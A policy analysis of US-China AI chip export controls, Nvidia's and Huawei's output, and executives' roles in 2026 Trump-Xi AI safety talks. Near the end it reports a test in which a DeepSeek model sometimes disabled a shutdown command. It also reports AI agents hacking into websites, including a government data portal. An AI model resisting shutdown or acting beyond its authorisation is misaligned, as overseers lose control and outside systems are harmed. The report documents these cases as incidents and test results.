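Nvidia's accounts for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, allow a rough test of the claim about research. edgar.tools' *Segment Information* gives revenue by country, and *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* gives research spending. The last column below excludes revenue from China and reduces research spending in proportion.

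| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2026 without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $130.5 billion | $215.9 billion | $196.3 billion |
| Revenue from China and Hong Kong | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion | None |
| China's share of revenue | 19.2% | 9.1% | None |
| Research spending | $12.9 billion | $18.5 billion | $16.8 billion |

Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research in fiscal 2026. At that ratio, losing its Chinese sales would have cut research spending by $1.7 billion, and the company would still have spent 30% more than the year before. It could also have afforded to keep its full research budget, because it made $141.5 billion before tax after paying for all its research. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 71%, the Chinese sales contributed about $14 billion of that profit.

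The example may understate the loss, because the licence requirement of April 2025 had already reduced Chinese sales. If China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia would have earned about $27 billion more and, at the same ratio of research spending to revenue, spent $2.3 billion more on research. But research spending rose by 43% in the year Chinese revenue fell by a fifth, so Nvidia was not setting its research budget by its sales to China.

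The figure for China is imprecise. During fiscal 2026, Nvidia began assigning revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered instead of where products are shipped, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A Chinese company's purchase for a data centre in Malaysia can therefore count as Chinese revenue, while a server that an American manufacturer sells to China may not.

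Nvidia has since grown so much that its research budget depends even less on sales to China. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is more than its Chinese revenue for all of fiscal 2026. Nvidia again assumes no data-centre computing sales to China in its $130 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

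The argument that sales to a rival preserve a lead is stronger for chip-making equipment. Lam Research and KLA each earned more than 40% of their revenue in China in fiscal 2024, and a complete ban on those sales could force them to cut research or accept lower profits.

### What controls have cost other American suppliers

The costs of export controls now fall on more of the economy. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to a US Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026).

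*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most detailed study of those costs. It compares American companies that had Chinese customers on BIS's restriction lists with exporters to China of similar size in the same industry that had no listed customers, from three years before the listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and their employment by 6.6%. These suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared these would resell the goods, and did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries.

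The study also estimated that the listings reduced the suppliers' market value by $130 billion. In the weeks around a listing, a typical supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, which comes to $857 million for each of 156 suppliers. This was a one-time fall in investors' valuation of the companies, not a yearly loss of sales. The study does not show that the suppliers did less research. It measured capital expenditure, which did not fall significantly. Its data end in 2022 and 2023, too early to show much about the effects of the AI chip limits.

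CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* measured research spending at 30 large chip companies. Those that said the October 2022 rules had affected them spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the previous two, while the others spent 27% more. The AI boom probably explains much of the gap, because the rules covered the products that were selling best. The Huawei restrictions of 2019 give a cleaner comparison because they came before the boom. After those restrictions, affected and unaffected companies both raised their research spending by about 30%.

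Forecasts of serious harm from export controls can depend on the assumption that research spending falls in proportion to sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants few controls, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales and $14 billion in research spending in the first year. The research figure is the lost sales multiplied by 17.7%, the share of revenue that the industry spent on research in 2024. Like the National Academy's 1987 estimate of what controls cost, it relies heavily on one ratio. The paper's estimate also covers every kind of chip, including the sensors and microcontrollers in cars, which the AI rules don't restrict. Under ITIF's mildest scenario, in which restrictions on listed companies reduce sales to China by a tenth, the same method gives a research loss of about $1.4 billion.

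A control can also cost American companies sales without depriving China of much. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper, found that American measures reduced US chip exports but increased exports of chip-making equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore. Some of the increase from Singapore may have come from American companies' own factories there. The finding supports the toolmakers' complaint about foreign competitors more than it supports Nvidia's case, because Nvidia's main non-American competitor in China is Huawei.

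### How many AI chips China makes, and how good they are

Two American research organisations have compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's. In 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast three years of production, and Epoch AI made estimates in 2026.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei AI chips | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
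| CFR | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| CFR | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

To be generous to Huawei, CFR assumed that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later adopted the same figure as its best estimate. Bloomberg's sources had implied about 300,000 of Huawei's leading model, the 910C, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Outsiders had evidently underestimated Huawei or could not count its chips reliably, but even the higher figures leave it far behind.

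Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' combined processing speed. It puts Huawei at 880,000 for 2026 and Nvidia at 23 million. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* describes one of the more ambitious. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the AI computing power that China makes, which would put national output near 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

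Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 950DT's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, half that of the H200 and more than three times that of the H20, and it reads memory as fast as the H20 does. The H200, which Trump approved for export, is therefore better than anything Huawei makes, but the H20 is now worse for training than the 950DT.

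High-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, limits Huawei's production more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they gave them all their advanced capacity. Epoch AI estimated where Huawei would get the memory for its 2026 chips:

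| Source of memory | Chips it could supply in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign memory stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Foreign memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to replace. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if the company had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

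The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained revenue increases at two distributors and calls them "highly speculative". It also assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026, which no outsider can check. The forecasts for later years depend on how fast Chinese memory makers improve. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

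Huawei's own forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year also suggests a large gap, since Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in that much about every ten days. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs three for similar work.

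### Did American controls create the competitor?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* dates the announcement of China's main industrial plan, Made in China 2025, to 2015, seven years before the AI chip rules. American companies could still sell China a wide range of chips and equipment then, but easy access to American chips had not persuaded Beijing to give up its plan. The trade brought the companies revenue and also helped China build up its own industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

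The controls probably made the effort more urgent, as CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues. An earlier rule gives better evidence of how Chinese companies respond to export controls. In 2006 BIS drafted restrictions on selling China 77 categories of goods with military uses. It dropped 18 of them after public comments, and the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

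The affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%, while their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the controlled technologies. The two groups of importers compared may have differed from the start, because one reason for dropping a product was that other countries sold it. More patents also do not necessarily mean better products. But the study makes it hard to argue that controls leave a rival's research unchanged.

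American limits on Nvidia's AI chips give Huawei customers, while limits on lithography machines and memory restrict what it can make for them. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's weakness to the latter limits. A government could therefore keep the equipment controls and allow chip sales, which is the most sensible version of Nvidia's case.

The best argument for selling is that it could slow Huawei's progress on software. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and they improve when demanding customers find faults. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. With plenty of Nvidia chips, developers like DeepSeek would have less reason to try Ascend again. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning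 to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

In the short term, though, selling China more Nvidia chips would probably not reduce Huawei's sales much, because Huawei can likely sell all the chips it makes. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its supply is still widening.

The Chinese government has also protected Huawei's market, by discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding up imports of the H200 after Washington had agreed to the sales. The brokerage Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. Looser American rules could have prevented only part of that fall.

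### How much computing power sales would add

The case for blocking sales is that the United States has far more AI computing power than China and that large sales would narrow the gap. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the effect of selling the B30A. Nvidia was planning this chip for China, with half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price. The paper projected that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A.

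Neither case happened, because Trump refused to approve Blackwell chips but allowed the H200, and smuggling continued. The lower ratio also assumes that China would let its companies buy B30As in very large numbers, which is doubtful given its treatment of the H20 and H200. Saif Khan, a co-author, gave Epoch AI feedback on its study of Huawei, so the two sets of estimates are not fully independent.

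The four companies licensed to buy Nvidia's H200 could reportedly buy up to 400,000 chips between them. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so these would count as up to 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 but less than 2% of Nvidia's. A sale of that size would add a lot to Chinese computing power while doing little for Nvidia's research.

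The licensed H200s would increase China's AI computing power by an estimated 14% to 72%, depending on how much it already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses China's AI usage to estimate that it has between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the minimum needed for that usage, and the higher one assumes that only a fifth of total capacity is in use at any time. Chinese companies do not publish how many chips they have or how heavily they use them, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power above 70%, a figure that depends on similar guesses about other countries.

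Chinese founders have named export controls as the main constraint on their progress, ahead of a lack of money or engineers, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls. Their complaint is more believable because it encourages Washington to keep the controls, though a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for falling behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* also supports the complaint, reporting that many Chinese companies still push for Nvidia hardware, particularly for training.

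### Does dependence give Washington leverage?

Chinese developers have depended on American technology. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

Turning that dependence into leverage is harder. The American government can withhold future shipments, but the chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working. Buyers who expect a ban can also stock up. In the last months of 2024, before controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of it, and Huawei was still building chips with them in 2026.

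A threat to cut off supplies also gives the buyer a reason to find other suppliers. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, writes that Chinese authorities see American chips as a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time, and would rather accept weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. Beijing appears determined to avoid the reliance on Western designs that, in Cappiello's view, held back Soviet computing.

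MacCarthy concludes that the controls are out of date because they only speed China's move to self-sufficiency. But if China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States does, selling more chips will not prevent it either. Since August 2026, China has approved chip imports case by case, which lets it supply the companies that need them most while steering other buyers to Huawei. The United States therefore supplies computing power without creating much lasting dependence on American chips.

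### Rare earths and China's own controls

China has leverage that the Soviet Union mostly lacked. Galeev and Sastry point out that it can retaliate by withholding materials the chip industry needs, and that its technology companies have large export markets.

China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025. On 2 July the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirements it had imposed on chip-design software in May, and the H20 reversal followed two weeks later. S&P Global (2025) quoted policy experts who thought Washington had exchanged the controls for rare earths. One of them, Tahra Hoops of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said the United States was "essentially being forced to trade away export controls" because it had no domestic alternative. Her group has an interest in looser rules, but Lutnick and Bessent said much the same about the H20.

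The episode somewhat supports the idea that dependence creates leverage, though in this case China held the leverage. China's leverage worked because American manufacturers could not replace the magnets quickly. Using it also gave the United States a reason to develop other suppliers, much as American controls have done for China.

Beijing can also put pressure on Nvidia directly. Chinese antitrust regulators have preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the conditions on its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-K FY2025* (2026). They object that Nvidia followed American export controls by supplying China with weaker products. China could therefore penalize Nvidia for obeying American law.

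In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

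These controls would probably give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do. American manufacturers had no quick substitute for Chinese magnets, but American AI developers have strong models of their own. The exemptions would also let foreigners keep using the Chinese models they already have. The draft may be more useful to Beijing for keeping its best technology at home, or as a concession in a later negotiation.

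## Technology executives in diplomacy and AI safety talks

In 2026, Washington and Beijing discussed AI safety as well as chips and rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI safety at three meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. American technology executives attended, or planned to attend, events around all three.

### Guests, advisers and parties to a commitment

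Executives have played three roles in diplomacy: guest or go-between, technical adviser, and party to a commitment.

Executives who join a delegation or attend a state dinner as guests get time with leaders, even if they say nothing of substance to the other side. A guest who carries messages becomes a go-between, as the chairman of Hughes did in 1993 when he told American officials that China would recommit to missile limits if Washington dropped sanctions. Governments like go-betweens because they can disown them. The risk is that the go-between wants a particular answer, as Hughes did because it wanted to sell satellites.

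A technical adviser tells officials what a product can do and whether they could verify compliance with a proposed limit. The adviser may have the same stake in the outcome as a go-between, but officials can compare the advice with what competitors and independent scientists tell them.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Nobody could punish a company for breaking the promise. But self-interest does less harm when a company makes a commitment of its own than when it acts as a go-between, because it is offering to restrain itself.

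### Three Cold War precedents

In the early 1950s CoCom embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. In 1953 the London businessman Jack Perry led a group of British traders, later called the Icebreakers, to Beijing. They competed with the "Old China hands", the established firms that had dominated the trade before the communists took power. Chinese officials supported the Icebreakers and exploited the competition between the two groups. The Icebreakers campaigned against the embargo in Britain, partly out of public view.

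Britain abolished the differential for its own exports in 1957, against American wishes, and most other CoCom members followed. The traders' campaign probably pushed the government towards this, but ministers had other reasons too. China could get many of the embargoed goods through the Soviet Union, and British manufacturers wanted new markets. The traders already shared Beijing's goal, so Beijing did not need to control them, and its support made them more useful as lobbyists.

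American companies and Soviet trade officials set up the US-USSR Trade and Economic Council in 1973, with the support of both governments, after President Nixon met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in Washington. Donald Kendall, who ran PepsiCo, led the American side. His company had recently agreed to supply Pepsi to the Soviet Union and sell Soviet vodka in the United States. The council introduced companies to Soviet buyers and gave big American firms a reason to defend détente.

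Kendall lobbied against the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress passed it anyway in December 1974, and within a month the Soviet government repudiated its trade agreement with the United States. The council survived but could not preserve détente. After the invasion of Afghanistan, companies such as Control Data lost the large Soviet orders they had hoped for.

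In July 1957 Cyrus Eaton, who had made a fortune in steel and railways, paid for 22 scientists from ten countries to meet in Pugwash, his home village in Nova Scotia, and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist took part. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had organised the meeting, and Eaton left the content of the discussions to the scientists.

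In 1962, American and Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The governments still could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests.

Eaton favoured trade with the Soviet Union and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The organisers came to keep their distance from him because his sympathy for Moscow made the conferences easier to dismiss. But nobody at the meeting he paid for was negotiating over his business, which distinguishes him from both the Icebreakers and Kendall.

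### The three meetings of 2026

| Meeting | American technology executives | Chips | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Huang and Cook joined the trip | US official said export controls did not come up | Talks on shared standards, no agreement |
| Washington, September | Altman, Huang and Cook due at the state dinner | No chip measure among the reported outcomes | Regular dialogue and an incident channel |
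| Shenzhen, November | Musk and Google leaders due at a parallel business summit | US rules tightened three days earlier | Humans to take part in major military decisions, other "guardrails" undefined |

In May, Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined the American delegation to the Trump-Xi talks late, and Tim Cook of Apple also made the trip (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The American and Chinese governments discussed working together on safety standards but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls.

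Chips may still have mattered to both sides. Washington had already approved H200 sales, but Beijing was still holding them up. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither side had announced any by early June. Nvidia also wanted to avoid new controls, but the outcome is weak evidence of Huang's influence because many officials trying to preserve the trade truce wanted the same thing.

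Anthropic affected the May agenda, though not through an executive in the delegation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute traced part of the interest in safety to the company's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics systems stayed exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication.

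### Did the September meeting produce anything?

Reports of the Washington meeting seem contradictory. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said on the morning of 24 September, before the talks, that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and expected no moves towards guardrails. Late the following night, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents.

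Both reports are accurate. Trump was talking about limits on the technology, and he spoke before the meeting. The incident channel only lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, and sets no such limits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described both the agreed channel and the lack of major breakthroughs at the summit. Stan's headline about talks that produced nothing adds to the confusion because it appeared five days before the September meeting but refers to the one in May.

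Trump also said that China's position was to leave AI alone, which is doubtful. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day.

The agreement had two parts, a dialogue on AI and the incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both parts the next day.

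Officials appear to have done most of the negotiating before the leaders met. MacCarthy credits the agreement to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in talks the weekend before. According to *AI titans to attend Xi White House dinner* (Gold, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI was due at the state dinner, and Huang and Cook reportedly were too. No public evidence links any of these executives to the agreement's terms.

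The terms also lacked detail. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These details matter because a channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

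### What "minimum guardrails" covered

Bessent raised expectations for Shenzhen in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. By his account, the phrase did not commit either country to anything specific, such as a test, a limit on capability or a delay in releasing a model.

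The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both this account and a narrower version, in which he said neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

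This goes further than the understanding of November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new one also covers conventional operations, if they are "major". But nobody has said publicly what counts as major or how involved the human must be. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week later that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

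The understanding also does not cover civilian AI, where most recent incidents have happened. The leaders took very different public positions on that subject, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day they met. Xi's call for cooperation is less of a concession than it may seem, because rules that slowed the most advanced developers would mostly slow American ones.

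### How executives could help

Governments need AI companies' help to carry out even the modest agreements they have reached. If an American model breaks into a foreign computer system during a test, its developer will usually know first. Washington can't warn Beijing through the new channel until the developer reports the incident, and officials will then need the company's engineers to explain what the model did and whether it has stopped.

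New Vision's *Nvidia scandal looms over US-China AI talks* (2026), an AFP report, says OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In October, researchers with roots in California said that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map application. Tencent acknowledged unintended web browsing, said it had found no deliberate targeting, and attributed the activity to tests of other companies' models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese developers are afraid to reveal things that might hurt their reputations. A channel for voluntarily reporting incidents would therefore probably carry more American reports than Chinese ones.

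Executives also have contacts that officials lack. Huang had dealt with the heads of Chinese technology companies for years, and an informal conversation between engineers can show what the other side would accept before a government has to propose it. Above all, companies can carry out what governments promise. If the two governments ever agree to test models before release, the companies that develop them will have to run the tests or hand over the models.

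These arguments apply mainly to the heads of companies that develop advanced models. They apply poorly to the heads of chip suppliers, unless the talks cover tracking chips or building verification into them. They also justify including an executive as an adviser or a party to a commitment much more than as a guest. For example, Altman could have explained OpenAI's incidents to Chinese officials in a technical meeting without going to the dinner.

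### How they could get in the way

The first danger is that chip sales become part of the bargain. An executive who wants chip licences has a reason to recommend them as a way to create the goodwill that a safety agreement seems to require. By their own account, American officials tied the H20 chip to talks on rare-earth magnets in 2025. Just before the Shenzhen summit, an American official said, "We do not negotiate American export controls" (Stan, 2026, *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit*), but the H20 episode had given Chinese negotiators good reason to doubt this.

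A rival government can also gain a lobbyist, as Beijing did with the Icebreakers. Press reports said Beijing hoped Huang would keep lobbying Washington for looser chip rules. This does not show that Huang was acting for China, since he would have pressed for those sales anyway. China also held up Nvidia's chips and pursued an antitrust case against the company. But a government can benefit from a foreign executive even while harassing him, because the pressure gives him more reason to ask for help at home.

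Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Huang kept out of negotiations with China. Her concern was reasonable for any talks that might touch on chips. A dinner would be less worrying if the public could know what guests said there. Barring executives from discussing their pending licence applications on diplomatic trips would deal with most of the problem, if someone kept a record of the conversations.

The same objection applies to executives who want tighter controls. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued for restricting China's access to chips, and they compete with Chinese developers. An adviser from either company might exaggerate the danger of Chinese models or favour a safety standard that its own products already meet. Bessent also mixed safety with competition when he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

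### November as a test

The Shenzhen meeting came a week after Huang resigned from Nvidia and three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, whom MacCarthy quotes, thought the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy predicted that the talks would go ahead, and they did. Bessent said the two leaders did not discuss the allegations about Huang.

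These events count against the claim that China will discuss safety only if it gets chips. Xi agreed to the military understanding although Washington had just made chips harder to rent, and Bessent said after the meeting that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy. The November events also count against the idea that the talks needed Huang as a go-between, since he no longer ran Nvidia and the Treasury was handling the dialogue.

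Other executives were in Shenzhen for a business conference held alongside the leaders' meeting. Elon Musk was heading there, and AsiaOne's *Chinese, US business leaders to attend APEC summit in Shenzhen* (2026) listed leaders from Google and Boeing among those due to attend. The conference programme covered regional trade, connectivity and the digital economy, according to *CATL, Baidu, Google and Boeing among global firms* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The executives were guests, and nothing published suggests that they helped or hindered the AI safety talks.

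One meeting cannot settle much, though, because both leaders wanted it to succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January, Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and Xi was hosting the summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug on the airport tarmac and a meeting of about an hour. Xi could hardly have walked out over a rule published that week without giving up what else he wanted from the meeting.

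The leaders' promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions also came with no definitions or inspections, so it does not require either army to change its plans. China might want something in return for a more demanding commitment, such as opening its most advanced models to foreign testers, and chips would be an obvious request. The events of November are little evidence of what China would do in that case. China may also still retaliate for the new rule, for instance at the next Trump-Xi meeting in Miami in mid-December.

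Huang's resignation, the new chip rule and the Republican losses in the midterm elections also came within a few weeks of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. The May meeting is equally weak evidence from the opposite case, since Huang attended, Washington had eased its chip rules, and the governments reached no agreement on safety. Both meetings fit the view that executives hinder the talks, but two meetings are too few to establish it, and officials had spent the six months between them preparing for the second.

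### Limits proposed by the developers

AI companies have begun to suggest agreements of their own. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise only after developers showed they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

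Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without improving its score. Export officials know this problem well from MTOPS and from the limits that Nvidia designed the H20 to fit.

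The proposals would make companies parties to a commitment that involves some sacrifice. A cap on the most capable models would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first and give their competitors time to catch up. Anthropic has gone a little further by acting alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay may not improve safety much, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

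A shared limit could also protect the companies already ahead. Chinese developers who accepted it would give up the chance to overtake them, while a refusal would give American companies an argument for tighter chip controls. This helps explain why, as Stan reported in September, Beijing had dismissed an earlier slowdown proposal from the industry as fearmongering. Trump, by contrast, told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position". Companies can agree on a measure among themselves, but they need the governments to bring China in.

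### Talks among scientists

Scientists have been holding unofficial talks since before the governments took up the subject. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao of China, all prominent computer scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

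- copy or improve itself without human approval
- take steps to increase its own power unduly
- help people build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- deceive its makers about its abilities or its willingness to break these rules

The statement invoked the scientific cooperation of the Cold War, and the format and its weaknesses are close to those of Pugwash. Soviet scientists at Pugwash could not stray far from their government's position, and Chinese scientists face a similar constraint. None of the participants can make a company stop a training run.

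Some unofficial talks have included companies. In 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva with the American government's knowledge. The talks drew on the companies' expertise without involving their chief executives in presidential diplomacy. Because the talks were private, participants could speak more frankly, but outsiders cannot easily know whether commercial matters came up.

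The scientists' five rules are more specific than anything Trump and Xi have agreed. They are also more specific than OpenAI's proposal in that they name dangerous behaviour, whereas a perplexity limit would restrict general ability. The companies have the advantage of being able to carry out their own proposals. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research institute, told AFP before Shenzhen that binding agreements between governments might be hard to reach soon, and that exchanges among technical and policy researchers were more likely to make progress. Her own field would benefit from such exchanges, but the vague agreement the leaders then reached supports her view.

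The two countries' specialists increasingly appear to mean the same things when they discuss AI safety. MacCarthy points to a recent report on advanced AI from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control in terms that Western researchers also use.

Chinese testers are also producing results that others could check. In October Fangcun AI, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, reported on a small DeepSeek model. When the testers told the model that they would shut it down but gave it no clear instructions on how to respond, it sometimes disabled the shutdown command and kept working. DeepSeek usually publishes its models for download, so American researchers could repeat the test without chip sales or permission from either government.
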